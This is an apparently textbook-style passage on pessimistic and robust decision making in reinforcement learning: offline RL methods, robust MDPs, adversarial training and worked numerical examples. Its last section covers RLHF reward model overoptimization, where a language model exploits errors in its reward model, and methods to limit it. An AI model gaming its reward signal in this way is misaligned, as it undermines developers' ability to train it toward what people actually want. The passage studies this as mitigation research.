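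A more persuasive result of theirs concerns ten options, of which a random five have plenty of data and the rest have one trial each. In at least 99.6% of cases, the upper bound on regret is lower for the pessimist than for the optimist, because the pessimist needs good data on only one good option, whereas the optimist needs it on all the bad ones. With two options, that minimum falls to 50%. In simulations too, the share of problems in which pessimism was the best of the three rules grew with the number of options.

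Real data are often more favourable than this random selection, because the doctors and drivers who produce them are trying to do well. Rashidinejad and colleagues make a similar assumption in their optimality results, where they compare methods only on problems whose data cover the best policy to a stated degree. The case for pessimism therefore depends on how people collect the data, and it is weak when the data come from random or incompetent behaviour.

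### NEUBAY: planning over a posterior instead

Ni and colleagues drop the penalty. Their algorithm, NEUBAY (short for "neutral Bayesian"), maximises the average reward over a posterior of possible models, whereas conservative methods in effect prepare for the worst model that the data allow.

They first tried this idea on two options. The data covered only the first, which paid off half the time. The agents then had 100 plays. A group of neural networks approximated the posterior, and their payoff predictions varied about ten times as much for the second option as for the first. With a large enough penalty on this variation, an agent always played the first option. Without a penalty, the agent tried the second option briefly and then kept to whichever seemed better. It earned slightly less than the penalised agent when the second option was worse, and clearly more when it was better.

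The Bayesian agent has an advantage here that it lacked in the choice between A and B, because it can switch options during deployment. Trying the second option five times loses 2 units of reward if that option yields 0.1 per play, whereas never trying it loses 40 if it yields 0.9. An agent that had to commit to one option for all 100 plays would lose 40 units by choosing wrongly in either case.

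For robots, NEUBAY trains 100 networks to predict rewards and next states. Each imagined run follows one of these networks throughout, and an agent with a memory learns to do well across all of them. The run stops when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. These runs often last from 64 to 512 steps, far longer than is usual in such methods. Each value target combines the predicted rewards with a stored value for the state where the run ends, which is the part most prone to overestimation. Longer runs give that stored value less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, its weight falls from 95% after five steps to 8% after 256.

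Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It set new best average scores on seven, although only three of those gains were statistically significant. On a dataset of imperfect attempts to twirl a pen with a robot hand, for example, the best score rose from 74.1 to 91.3. Overall, the best pessimistic methods stayed ahead:

| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method compared |
|---|---|---|
| Running, hopping and walking (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
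| The same robots, narrower data (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Ant-like robot in a maze (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The last two rows compare only methods that learn a model. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality ones with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality ones with narrow coverage. This fits the argument from data collection. Pessimism does well when it is good to stay close to the data, and a Bayesian agent does better when the data show mostly poor behaviour.

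Two details complicate the comparison. NEUBAY avoids explicit penalties, but Ni and colleagues don't count general remedies for overestimation from online learning as pessimism. They also tuned two settings for each dataset by running the finished policies in the real environment, which a designer with only offline data couldn't do. The competing methods commonly rely on similar tuning.

### How to use the uncertainty, and how much to subtract

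How a penalty varies across options matters as well as its size, because a penalty that is equal for every option doesn't change which one the agent chooses.

Further tests by Ni and colleagues suggest that how an agent uses its uncertainty can matter more than how much it subtracts. They added penalties of different sizes to NEUBAY and changed nothing else. On the 12 datasets with running, hopping and walking robots, the average score was 80.1 with no penalty, 79.8 with a penalty weight of 0.04 and 80.4 with a weight of 0.2, but it fell to 73.1 with a weight of 1 and 57.4 with a weight of 5. They then used the penalty's measure of disagreement only to decide when to stop an imagined run. Stopping at the highest disagreement in the data gave 80.1, while stopping at a level that 10% of the data exceeded gave 22.5. The earlier stops left the agent relying on inflated stored values.

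The effect of a penalty varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. A penalty raised the score for one hopping dataset from 54.2 to 105.8, close to the best result of 110.8. On the four maze tasks where NEUBAY had any success, even the smallest penalty cut the average score from 43.2 to 5.0. No single penalty weight suited every dataset that benefited, so a designer can't assume that adding a little pessimism is safe.

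### The survival instinct

Pessimism can also produce good behaviour that does not depend on accurate values. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, including conservative Q-learning and two provably pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI. For many of the agents, they replaced the rewards in the data with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards.

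One task was to make a one-legged robot hop forward as fast as possible without falling. Agents trained with ATAC on the wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that had produced the data, and better than an agent that only imitated the data. Sometimes they beat agents trained on the true rewards. They also stayed upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards favoured staying upright.

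Li and colleagues explain this as the combined effect of two biases, one in the algorithm and one in the data. A pessimistic agent expects the worst wherever the data end, so it prefers actions that keep it within the data for a long time, a preference they call the survival instinct. The data are biased because a run ends when the robot falls, so the long runs are the ones in which it hopped well. To stay within the data, the agent therefore has to keep hopping.

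Suppose all rewards in the data are zero, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent assumes it will lose 1 per step forever once it leaves the data. Leaving is then worth −10. An action that leads out of the data after one step is worth −9, and one that leads out after 20 steps is worth about −1.2. The agent picks the second action without any information about the task. It may still prefer to stay within the data when the rewards are reversed. If hopping forward appears to lose 0.5 per step, hopping forever is worth −5, which is better than leaving.

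The explanation works only if falling looks to the agent like leaving the data. When Li and colleagues used false rewards, they edited the hopping and walking data to remove the records of the final step before a run ended. If those records had shown that a fall ends the task with no further reward, an agent with reversed rewards would have had a reason to fall at once.

The effect disappears where the data lack a helpful bias. All runs of the simulated cheetah last 1,000 steps, so survival does not show how well it runs. Agents trained on the cheetah data with false rewards mostly did no better than the policy that collected the data. More varied data can also make a pessimistic agent worse if its rewards are wrong. With false rewards, agents did worse when the hopping and walking data came from many different policies, because they could then stay within the data in many ways, not all of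 them good. Conservative Q-learning with false rewards failed almost completely with the walking robot.

These results also make high scores on standard datasets harder to interpret, because an agent can earn them partly by staying within well-chosen data. Li and colleagues suggest that researchers also train each algorithm on false rewards, to see how much of its score depends on the true ones. They warn that if a dataset is biased against the behaviour its user wants, even correct rewards may not produce that behaviour.

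### When the agent starts learning online

Designers often train an agent on existing data and then let it improve through its own experience. The pessimism that protected the agent in the first stage then keeps it from exploring. An agent that rates A at 0.59 and B at −0.36 will keep choosing A and never learn how much reward B gives. If the penalty is a separate term, the designer can reverse its sign. The agent then compares upper bounds, 0.61 for A and 2.36 for B, and tries B.

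Conservative Q-learning has no such switch, because its pessimism is part of the stored values. Suppose the learned policy would earn 10, but its stored value is 2. Once online, the agent tries another action that earns only 4 and records that value accurately. The worse action now looks twice as good as the learned policy. The agent may abandon a good policy and have to learn it again, so its performance drops when it should start to improve.

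Cal-QL, which Mitsuhiko Nakamoto and colleagues proposed in 2023, limits how low the stored values can go. It stops pushing an action's value down once that value falls below what a reference policy earns, typically the policy that produced the data. If that policy earns 8, the learned policy's value stays near 8 or above, so an action worth 4 no longer looks attractive. The "Cal" stands for "calibrated", but the method requires much less than calibrated beliefs, since it allows a policy worth 10 to have a stored value of 8.

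NEUBAY avoids the problem by having its agent learn offline how to respond to surprises. The agent can learn this because an unfamiliar action turns out well in some of its imagined environments and badly in others. Once deployed, it adapts through its memory of recent events, without first raising any deliberately lowered values. But this means the agent tries uncertain actions in the real world, so Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalties where safety is critical.

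## Robust planning: preparing for the worst model in a set

A robust planner starts from a set of models that might be true. It evaluates each policy in the model where that policy does worst, and chooses the policy with the best result. The set can come from data, like the penalty that a pessimistic offline agent subtracts, or from an engineer who knows only that a robot will carry between two and four kilograms.

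*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015) traces the idea to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 treated a decision as a game against a malevolent Nature. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) dates the idea's first application to Markov decision processes to 1973. The modern theory dates from 2005, when Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed how to solve an important class of these problems efficiently. Wolfram Wiesemann and colleagues extended that class in 2013.

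### A game against the environment

A robust Markov decision process has the same kinds of states, actions and rewards as an ordinary one, but each action in each state has a set of possible lists of transition probabilities, called an uncertainty set, instead of a single list. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) describes this as a game with alternating moves. The agent picks an action, an adversary picks a list from that action's uncertainty set, and the next state is drawn at random using the probabilities in that list. The agent tries to maximize the total reward, while the adversary tries to minimize it.

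The robust value of a state is what the best action earns when the adversary replies as harmfully as it can: the immediate reward, plus the discounted value of the next state averaged over the least favourable probabilities in the set. In symbols, this is the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ × min_P Σ P(s′) V(s′) ]

Here P ranges over the uncertainty set for action a in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. An ordinary planner uses the same equation with a single fixed P. Both planners can solve it by starting from any values and applying the equation repeatedly until the values converge.

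Suppose a safe route gives a reward of 7, and a risky one gives 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The risky route's estimated chance of success is 0.8, and the true chance is known to lie between 0.6 and 0.9. A plain planner values the risky route at 8 and takes it. A robust planner values it at 6, the worst case, and takes the safe route. Subtracting a penalty of 2 from the plain estimate would have the same effect. Neu and Pike-Burke proved the corresponding equivalence for optimism, where a bonus replaces the penalty.

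If the true chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9, the risky route is worth 7.5 on average, so the robust choice, the safe route, gives up 0.5. The safe route is better by an average of 0.5 in the third of cases where the chance is below 0.7, and worse by an average of 1 in the rest. It is the better choice here only on worst-case reward. Its worst-case regret is higher, because it can be 2 worse than the risky route (if the chance is 0.9), while the risky route can be at most 1 worse than the safe one.

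The adversary's hostility matters as much as the uncertainty. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that if the environment picked its probabilities at random, the game would become an ordinary decision process, with a 0.75 chance of success in the example.

### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for every action in every state. This is correct only if the adversary's choice for one state-action pair does not limit its choices for the others, an assumption known as rectangularity.

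Suppose a traveller has to cross two bridges. Each holds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and the traveller knows that the two probabilities add up to 1.5. The worst joint chance of crossing is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the best is 0.5625, when both probabilities are 0.75, so the uncertainty hardly matters. But an adversary that picks each probability independently sets both to 0.6, which lowers the chance to 0.36. If crossing successfully is worth 10 and staying at home is worth 5, a robust planner that assumes this adversary stays at home, even though the traveller knows that the probabilities can't both be 0.6.

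Even when the errors really are independent, pessimism adds up over many states, just as UCRL2's optimism does. If an agent must cross ten bridges, each with an estimated 0.95 chance of success and a range from 0.90 to 1, its estimated chance of crossing all ten is 0.60, and the rectangular worst case is 0.35.

Planners make the assumption anyway because it makes the problem solvable. Without it, the planner can't work backwards one state at a time, since the worst choice at the second bridge depends on what the adversary did at the first. Wiesemann and colleagues proved that for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist. With rectangular sets, software by Meggendorfer and colleagues solves models with a million states in under a minute. The loose answer is also safe because the rectangular set contains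 every linked combination along with the impossible ones. The policy therefore earns at least its robust value on average, as long as the true model is in the set.

A milder version of the assumption allows the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state to be linked. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. If p can be anything from 0 to 1 and the adversary treats the actions separately, both look worthless. If the same p must apply to both, a planner that chooses between them by tossing a coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever p the adversary picks. Wiesemann and colleagues showed that planners can still solve this version efficiently, though the best policy may have to randomise.

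Links between states are harder to handle. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012), Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu limited how many times the adversary may depart from the estimated model. With two bridges estimated at 0.75 and one departure allowed, the worst case is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Goyal and Grand-Clement instead describe all the transition probabilities as fixed mixtures of a few uncertain factors, and let the adversary choose each factor separately. If two states depend on the same factor, the adversary can't make it favourable in one and unfavourable in the other. They give an efficient algorithm for this case. In their two numerical examples, its policy did better than one based on linking actions only within states, both on the estimated model and in the worst case. The approach is better suited to risks that rise and fall together than to the two bridges, whose risks offset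 each other.

### An adversary that pays for its changes

A hard boundary is an odd way to express doubt, because in the example with two routes the adversary may use 0.60 without penalty but may not use 0.59. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent measured departures from the estimated model by relative entropy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence that also appears in Lai and Robbins's limit on exploration. By this measure, a model is close to the estimated one if telling them apart would take many observations.

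Hansen and Sargent's adversary can work within a fixed limit on relative entropy, as Watson and Holmes describe it, or pay a price θ for each unit. In the second version, the adversary chooses the probabilities P(x) of the outcomes x to minimise

Σ P(x) V(x) + θ Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / P₀(x) )

where P₀ is the estimated model and V(x) the value of outcome x. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another must leave the total unchanged. This requires

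V(x) + θ ln( P(x) / P₀(x) )

to be the same number for every outcome. Solving for P(x) gives

P(x) = P₀(x) e^(−V(x)/θ) / Z, where Z = Σ P₀(x) e^(−V(x)/θ)

The adversary multiplies each estimated probability by a factor that falls exponentially with the value of the outcome, then divides the results by their sum, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The minimum is −θ ln Z, which the planner uses as the action's score.

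For the risky route, where the outcomes are worth 10 and 0 and the estimated chance of success is 0.8, the price has the following effect:

| Price θ | Chance of success the adversary picks | Score of the risky route |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 7.92 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 7.56 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 7.05 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 5.88 |

The planner switches to the safe route when the penalty weight falls below about 9.6. At a weight of 10, the adversary picks almost the same probability as the hard adversary did, but the planner still takes the risky route because that route's score includes the adversary's penalty of 1.09. With a fixed limit on relative entropy that allowed the same departure, the planner would score the risky route at 5.95 and take the safe one, so the two versions can lead to different choices.

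A chance of 0.60 has a relative entropy of about 0.105 from the estimate of 0.8. If 0.60 were the truth, the traveller would need about 29 trips, on average, before the evidence favoured it over 0.8 by 20 to 1. A designer can use this kind of calculation to set the penalty weight θ, based on how large an error could have gone unnoticed so far. However, relative entropy gives no protection against outcomes the estimated model rules out, because the penalty for introducing one is infinite. A planner that trusted the estimated model completely but had exponential risk aversion would also use the score −θ ln Z, so a planner's choices alone do not show whether it doubts the model or dislikes risk.

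### Training against an adversary

In 2017 Lerrel Pinto and colleagues applied the game between agent and adversary to deep reinforcement learning. They alternated between training two networks in a simulator, one that controlled a robot and an adversary that applied forces to disturb it. This made the controllers more robust to differences between the training and test environments, such as a change in the robot's mass or in friction, but the adversary had to be able to interfere with the simulator.

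*Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2024) removed that requirement. The agent learns a model of its environment, and a second network distorts the model's predictions. Training rewards the second network for lowering the agent's value and penalizes it for relative entropy, so it is a learned version of the penalized adversary. For a one-legged hopping robot, the second network learned to predict that the torso would rotate faster and the leg joints more slowly, which would make the robot harder to control.

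The tests changed a pendulum's mass, or the torso mass and friction of two walking robots, after the agents had been trained. The agents trained with the adversary did better than those without it in most tests. Their results often fell between those of ordinary agents and those of Pinto's method, as one would expect from an adversary that cannot act on the simulator. The experiments used three random seeds, which is few for a claim about robustness.

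More recent methods apply the idea while the agent is acting. Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, built a planner that looks a few steps ahead from the current state and solves the robust equation on sampled outcomes. The adversary in this equation can move up to a fraction ρ of the probability from good outcomes to bad ones. In one test, the agent had to cross an 8-by-8 grid of ice without falling into a hole. It moved in the intended direction 40% of the time and otherwise slipped to one side. Next to the holes, the planner's model overstated the chance of moving as intended by ρ, so with ρ = 0.3 that chance was 70% in the model.

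Shazman and colleagues ran each planner 1,000 times at each level of error. The average discounted returns included:

| Error in the model (ρ) | Robust planner | Plain planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.177 | 0.172 |
| 0.3 | 0.145 | 0.109 |
| 0.5 | 0.127 | 0.080 |

The standard errors are about 0.01, so the difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the other differences are too large for that. A plain planner with the true model scored 0.249, so at ρ = 0.5 robust planning recovered a little over a quarter of the performance lost to model error.

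The test favors the robust planner because the model erred only on the optimistic side and the planner was given the error's size and location. Searching far ahead also takes a lot of computation. With four actions and 50 samples for each, a three-step search already has 200³, or 8 million, branches.

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) adds robustness to an agent after training. Before each action, the agent simulates several short futures with its learned model. An adversary shifts every predicted state towards the lowest-value state it can find within a fixed radius, and the agent adjusts its action to do well despite these shifts. Unlike the adversary that is penalized for relative entropy, this one can introduce states to which the model assigned zero probability.

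The tests used a robot arm and the hopping robot, with five training seeds and 20 episodes per seed. They varied damping and gears in the arm, and torso mass and friction in the hopper. The method reduced the loss of performance in every test. Imagining futures without an adversary brought no gain in several tests, although even that helped the arm considerably. The agent also had to stop imagining when its models disagreed too much. Without that rule, it did worse than the unmodified agent in a test with the arm.

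### Offline pessimism as a game

An adversary that controls the model can also produce the pessimism an offline agent needs. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) turned a theoretical proposal by Masatoshi Uehara and Wen Sun into a working algorithm. The uncertainty set contains every model that stays close to the best-fitting one on the recorded states and actions, with no restriction elsewhere.

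Suppose the data contain 1,000 successful crossings of one bridge and none of another. A model in which the first bridge often collapses fits the data badly, so the adversary can make that bridge only slightly more dangerous. But the adversary can make the second bridge collapse every time, because no data contradict that. The planner therefore avoids the second bridge without needing an explicit penalty for uncertainty. The guarantee is similar to that of pessimistic value iteration. With enough data, the chosen policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover.

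Since the worst model in such a set is hard to find, RAMBO trains the model and the agent in turn. The model's training minimises

λ × (value of the agent's policy) − (log-likelihood of the data)

where λ is a small number that sets the strength of the adversary. Where there are data, the second term dominates and keeps the model accurate. Where there are none, only the first term has any effect.

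On the standard 12 datasets with running, hopping and walking robots, RAMBO averaged 68.9 points, compared with 57.9 for the same method without its adversary. The comparison somewhat favors RAMBO, because Rigter and colleagues chose the best of three settings for each dataset by running the finished policies, and one of those settings had no adversary. When a rule chose the setting from the training run alone, RAMBO averaged 65.5. On some datasets, the agent did best with no adversary.

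Many other offline methods fit the same framework. Ni and colleagues show that several model-free methods, which restrict the agent to actions like those in the data, correspond to robust planning with particular uncertainty sets. Methods that subtract a penalty for uncertainty correspond to the softer form of robust planning, which penalizes the adversary for changing the model.

The equivalence does not make every version work equally well. RAMBO's λ is only 0.0003. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of other values on a dataset of cheetah runs. Below 0.005, the adversary made no clear difference to the agent's value estimates. At 0.05, the estimates fell to very large negative numbers, and at 0.1 the training collapsed. The designer therefore has only a narrow range of λ in which the adversary can have an effect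 without ruining the training.

Qiao and colleagues limit the adversary by a distance, ξ, which has a plain physical meaning. For each recorded step, the adversary may replace the next state with the lowest-valued state within ξ of it, and the model learns to predict states of about that value. Raising ξ from 0.01 to 10 gradually lowered the value estimates without causing a collapse. Matching values alone could lead the model to predict impossible movements, so Qiao and colleagues also train it to reproduce the recorded transitions, with more weight on those that help it meet the pessimistic target.

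Their method, ROMI, averaged 79.5 on the 12 datasets, compared with 67.0 for RAMBO in the same tests. A method that uses count-based penalties reached 77.3, so most of the gain over RAMBO does not depend on an adversary. NEUBAY, which has no explicit pessimism, did about as well as ROMI in separate tests. On nine datasets of low, medium and high quality from another collection, ROMI averaged 52.5 and conservative Q-learning averaged 51.8.

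### Is the robust planner too cautious?

Watson and Holmes write that a decision maker who follows Wald's original rule "treats all situations with extreme pessimism". The rule considers every possible outcome, regardless of the evidence about how likely it is. The risky route is therefore worth nothing under this rule, even if it has succeeded 999 times in 1,000. Uncertainty sets and entropy penalties answer this objection by keeping the worst-case model near the estimated one, and the designer can keep it nearer as data accumulate.

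Even with a smaller set, caution can lower an agent's reward, as a second experiment by Shazman and colleagues shows. The agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. In two narrow bands of the track, random disturbances were stronger than the planner's model assumed. When they were only moderately stronger, the robust planner earned less reward than the plain one with the same faulty model. As the disturbances grew, the plain planner's results fell while the robust planner's stayed almost level, until the robust planner did better. Each setting had 500 runs.

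Whether planning for the worst model is worthwhile depends on the size of the set, which designers often have to guess. Shazman and colleagues assume that ρ is known in advance but concede that it is hard to estimate in practice. ROMI's ξ has to be fixed before training, while the 2026 method of Herremans and colleagues lets the designer choose the size once the agent is in use. In tests with a changed torso mass, the hopping robot did about equally well with radii from 0.045 to 0.075, but worse with 0.12. The designer's choice can therefore be somewhat off, but not by a factor of two.

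Instead of preparing for the worst case, a designer can train the agent on simulators with randomly drawn settings, so that it does well on average. This avoids the loss of 0.5 in the two-route example, but it requires a prior over the settings. *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity* (Mueller, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) also found that if each simulated run keeps one setting throughout, the agent learns to infer the setting and then rely on it, so it starts cautiously but loses its robustness as the run goes on.

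They demonstrate this with an investor who cannot observe an asset's average return. Halfway through a test, the average switched from positive to negative. The agent trained on fixed settings had built up a large position and was slow to reduce it, because its estimate still relied on the old returns. An agent trained on settings that drift over time took a smaller position, adjusted much faster and ended with a substantially better result. Agents trained on changing settings also did better at hedging on real market data.

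Mueller and colleagues' agents stay robust without preparing for the worst, because their simulators keep them from ever becoming certain. But the method is for problems where the agent's actions do not affect the process it is uncertain about, as when a small investor watches a market. It does not suit a robot that has never crossed a bridge, because the robot cannot learn about the bridge by waiting.

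## Hopeful and cautious reward estimates in training language models

A gambler who overrates a slot machine can discover the mistake by playing it, because the payouts are real. A language model that learns from people's preferences usually gets no such correction, because its reward is an estimate produced by a second network. If that network overrates an answer, the answer gets the same inflated score every time the language model writes it.

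### Training against a reward model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. Designers first train the model to imitate good answers written by people. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, which is easier than writing an ideal answer. From these comparisons, designers train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r. They usually assume that

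P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would not change these percentages.

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

average score − β × (relative entropy from the reference model)

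The reference model is normally the one from the imitation stage, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. Liu and colleagues warn that without this penalty, the language model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

The best policy for this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely, but the reward model overrates one of them by two points. With β = 1, the trained model gives the overrated answer 7.4 times as often as the other; with β = 0.5, 55 times as often. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) finds more generally that the loss from training on a faulty reward model grows as the model's errors grow and as the penalty gets weaker.

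A designer can also leave the language model unchanged and use best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This method is prone to the optimizer's curse, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the winner's curse.

### How the true score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They then used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they optimised answers against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, but the large model's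 score rose and then fell, which they called overoptimization.

Let d be the square root of the relative entropy between the optimised policy and the original one. The gain in true score was close to

- d × (a − b × d) for best-of-N sampling
- d × (a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. By the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for N up to 1,000, then confirmed it with a test that went up to 60,000.

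Gao and colleagues think the fall in true quality comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping. Random errors alone would not explain the fall. If true quality and the errors were independent and normally distributed, Smith and Winkler's shrinkage formula would apply, and quality would rise more slowly than the score but would not fall.

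In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the true score at a given distance from the original model, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on comparisons. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4 judged quality.

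More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that if the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the relative entropy the designer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are candidates for a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit and may do harm. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%.

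Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, and a curve based on ln M explained 99.0%. A straight line in M explained 57.1%. The evidence that the best gain grows slowly with M is therefore stronger than the evidence for either curve.

### Combining several reward models

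Designers can also make the score pessimistic where the reward model is uncertain. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores. Suppose five models score answer A at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all five score answer B at 1.8. Averaging the scores favors A, 2 to 1.8, while taking the lowest score for each answer favors B, 1.8 to 1.

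| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Lowest score | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Average − 0.5 × variance | 0.0 | 1.8 |

Averaging ranks A first because of a single outlying score, so one faulty reward model can still distort the language model's training. Taking the lowest score protects against this as long as at least one reward model does not overrate the answer. The third rule penalises disagreement among the reward models, using a weight that the designer chooses (0.5 here).

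Running several large reward models takes a lot of memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as a reason to look for a measure of uncertainty that needs less of both. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the memory and computation needed by using one shared network with several small output layers, and takes the lowest of their scores.

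These methods reduce overoptimization but do not eliminate it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that groups of reward models did better than single ones, especially when the models were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. But some faults remained because every model in the group made similar errors. If five models all overrate long answers by two points, their scores match, so the penalty for disagreement is zero and the lowest score is also two points too high.

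Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, averaging n reward models shrinks the gap between the trained model's reward and the ideal at a rate of 1/√n, so using four times as many models would halve the gap. Averaging does this by making the estimates more accurate, without making them pessimistic. But it cannot remove errors that all the models share, such as those Eisenstein and colleagues found.

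### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a single reward model and penalised answers unlike those the language model typically gives. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers. The network's predictions tend to be worse for unusual answers, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. Curiosity-based exploration methods use the same kind of error as a bonus.

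The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with about 3 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on answers to questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested best-of-N sampling on other GSM8K questions, the harder mathematics problems in MATH-500 and the varied reasoning tasks in BigBench-Hard. The table gives the highest percentage of correct answers at any N up to 512, followed by the percentage at N = 512.

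| Tasks | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage that a large N caused. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy on GSM8K rose steadily with N when they used both scores, but their table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak.

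On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best. This resembles the survival instinct of offline agents, which can behave well with false rewards because they stay close to good data. On one GSM8K question, a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format ranked first among 1,000 by the reward model's score but 996th after the penalty. On another, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing answers in the expected format, which would not help if the language model's typical answers were bad.

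The predictor also had to be imperfect. Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more closely but gave lower accuracy, because they could also predict the features of unusual answers. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

A designer can instead leave the scores alone and limit N. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the true reward either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. Their method, HedgeTune, looks for that turning point, but it requires a sample of answers with known true rewards.

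### One formula for penalties and bonuses

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules for combining reward models, and their optimistic mirror image, from one formula. They treat the reward r of an answer as uncertain and replace it with an effective reward:

- pessimistic: −β × ln E[e^(−r/β)]
- optimistic: +β × ln E[e^(r/β)]

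E is the average over the possible rewards. The pessimistic version is the score from robust planning with an entropy-penalised adversary, except that here the adversary changes the reward instead of the next state. The optimistic version treats the probability that an answer is "optimal" as proportional to e^(r/β) and averages e^(r/β) over the possible rewards. High rewards count for more in this average, so uncertainty raises the result.

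If the uncertainty is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, the two versions become

μ − s²/2β and μ + s²/2β

With β = 1, the formula gives these effective rewards for a familiar answer and an unfamiliar one:

| Answer | Mean | Standard deviation | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.98 | 2.02 |
| Unfamiliar | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.38 | 3.63 |

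An optimist chooses the unfamiliar answer, as would a designer who wanted only the highest average reward and so used the means. A pessimist chooses the familiar answer unless β is above about 2.2.

The pessimistic version approaches the average of the reward models as β grows, and the lowest score as β approaches zero. When the uncertainty is normally distributed, it exactly equals the average minus the variance multiplied by a weight of 1/(2β). In principle, a designer no longer has to tune that weight separately, because β already appears in the training objective. But Hahami and colleagues note that limiting how far the language model moves and setting how much to distrust the reward model need not use the same value of β.

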